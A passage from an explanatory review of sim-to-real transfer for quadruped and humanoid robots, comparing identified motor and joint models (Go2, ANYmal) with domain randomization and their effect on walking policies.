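The identified parameters were not entirely realistic. The fitted body was 2.4 kg heavier than the unloaded one, though the payload weighed about twice that, and two of its moments of inertia rose by more than the payload could have caused. Sobanbabu and colleagues suspect that the recordings contained too little rolling and pitching to separate the parameters. The fitted model still produced better policies, as AdaptSim's less accurate parameters did for a simulated pendulum.

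Part of the improvement probably came from a term the default model lacks. Near its limit, a real motor delivers less torque than commanded, which the identified model represents as

τ = κ·tanh(τ_commanded/κ),

with κ about 25 N·m for the thigh joints. A command of 5 N·m then produces 4.9, but a command of 20 produces only 16.6. In a separate comparison of motor models, adding this curve with its own κ for each type of joint cut the forward jump's error by 45%. Multiplying all torques by one constant factor instead raised the error by 30%. The mismatch was structural, so changing the motor's strength alone couldn't correct it.

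The Go2 policies also followed commanded velocities without observing the body's velocity. A policy can therefore transfer without this observation, although the Laikago couldn't pace without it. The Go2 policies observed their own previous action, which may have helped.

Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, come closer to testing one nominal model against another. They trained three policies for ANYmal, a 53 kg quadruped, without randomizing the robot's dynamics. They did vary the terrain, the ground friction and pushes on the body. The rewards and training environment were the same for all three, and only the model of the joints differed:

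| Model of the joints | Commanded to walk forward at 1 m/s |
|---|---|
| Standard robot description, no motor model | lost control within about 3 seconds; a safety crane caught the robot |
| Neural network trained on recorded joint motion and torques | walked at about 0.85 m/s |
| Fitted physical parameters | walked at about 0.85 m/s |

The fitted model has 49 parameters: inertia, damping, friction and an angle offset for each of the 12 joints, and one delay for the whole robot. Bjelonic and colleagues measured them by hanging the robot in the air and moving its legs for about 20 seconds. They found a delay of 7.5 ms and considerable damping in the joints.

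All three policies observed an estimate of the body's velocity and used the same joint gains. A tolerant design was therefore not enough for ANYmal when the model left out the motors' dynamics. Xie and colleagues had already cited ANYmal as a robot that needs extra actuator modelling. Results from the two robots suggest that the controller's design and the nominal model's accuracy both matter, and that the accuracy a policy needs depends on the robot.

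Bjelonic and colleagues conclude that fitting these parameters removes the need to randomize the dynamics. The successful runs support this for walking, but the ANYmal comparison included no randomized policy, so it doesn't show whether randomization would have made the standard model work or slowed the robot down. The fitted model also omits the battery's current limit, which matters at higher speeds. ANYmal ran at about 4 m/s in simulation, but the limit held the real robot to about 3 m/s.

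Newer work on humanoids combines identification with randomization. *ReLoco* (2026), which trains a 64.5 kg humanoid to walk and to get up after a fall, fits the model with Bjelonic and colleagues' method, then randomizes contact, inertia, actuation and delay. In *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* (2026), the joint gains stay at their identified values for the first two phases of training. The third phase varies joint stiffness by 15% and the delay from 15 to 40 ms, along with the link masses and torque limits. Wide randomization comes last because the early phases train expert policies for another policy to copy, and it would make the copy less faithful.
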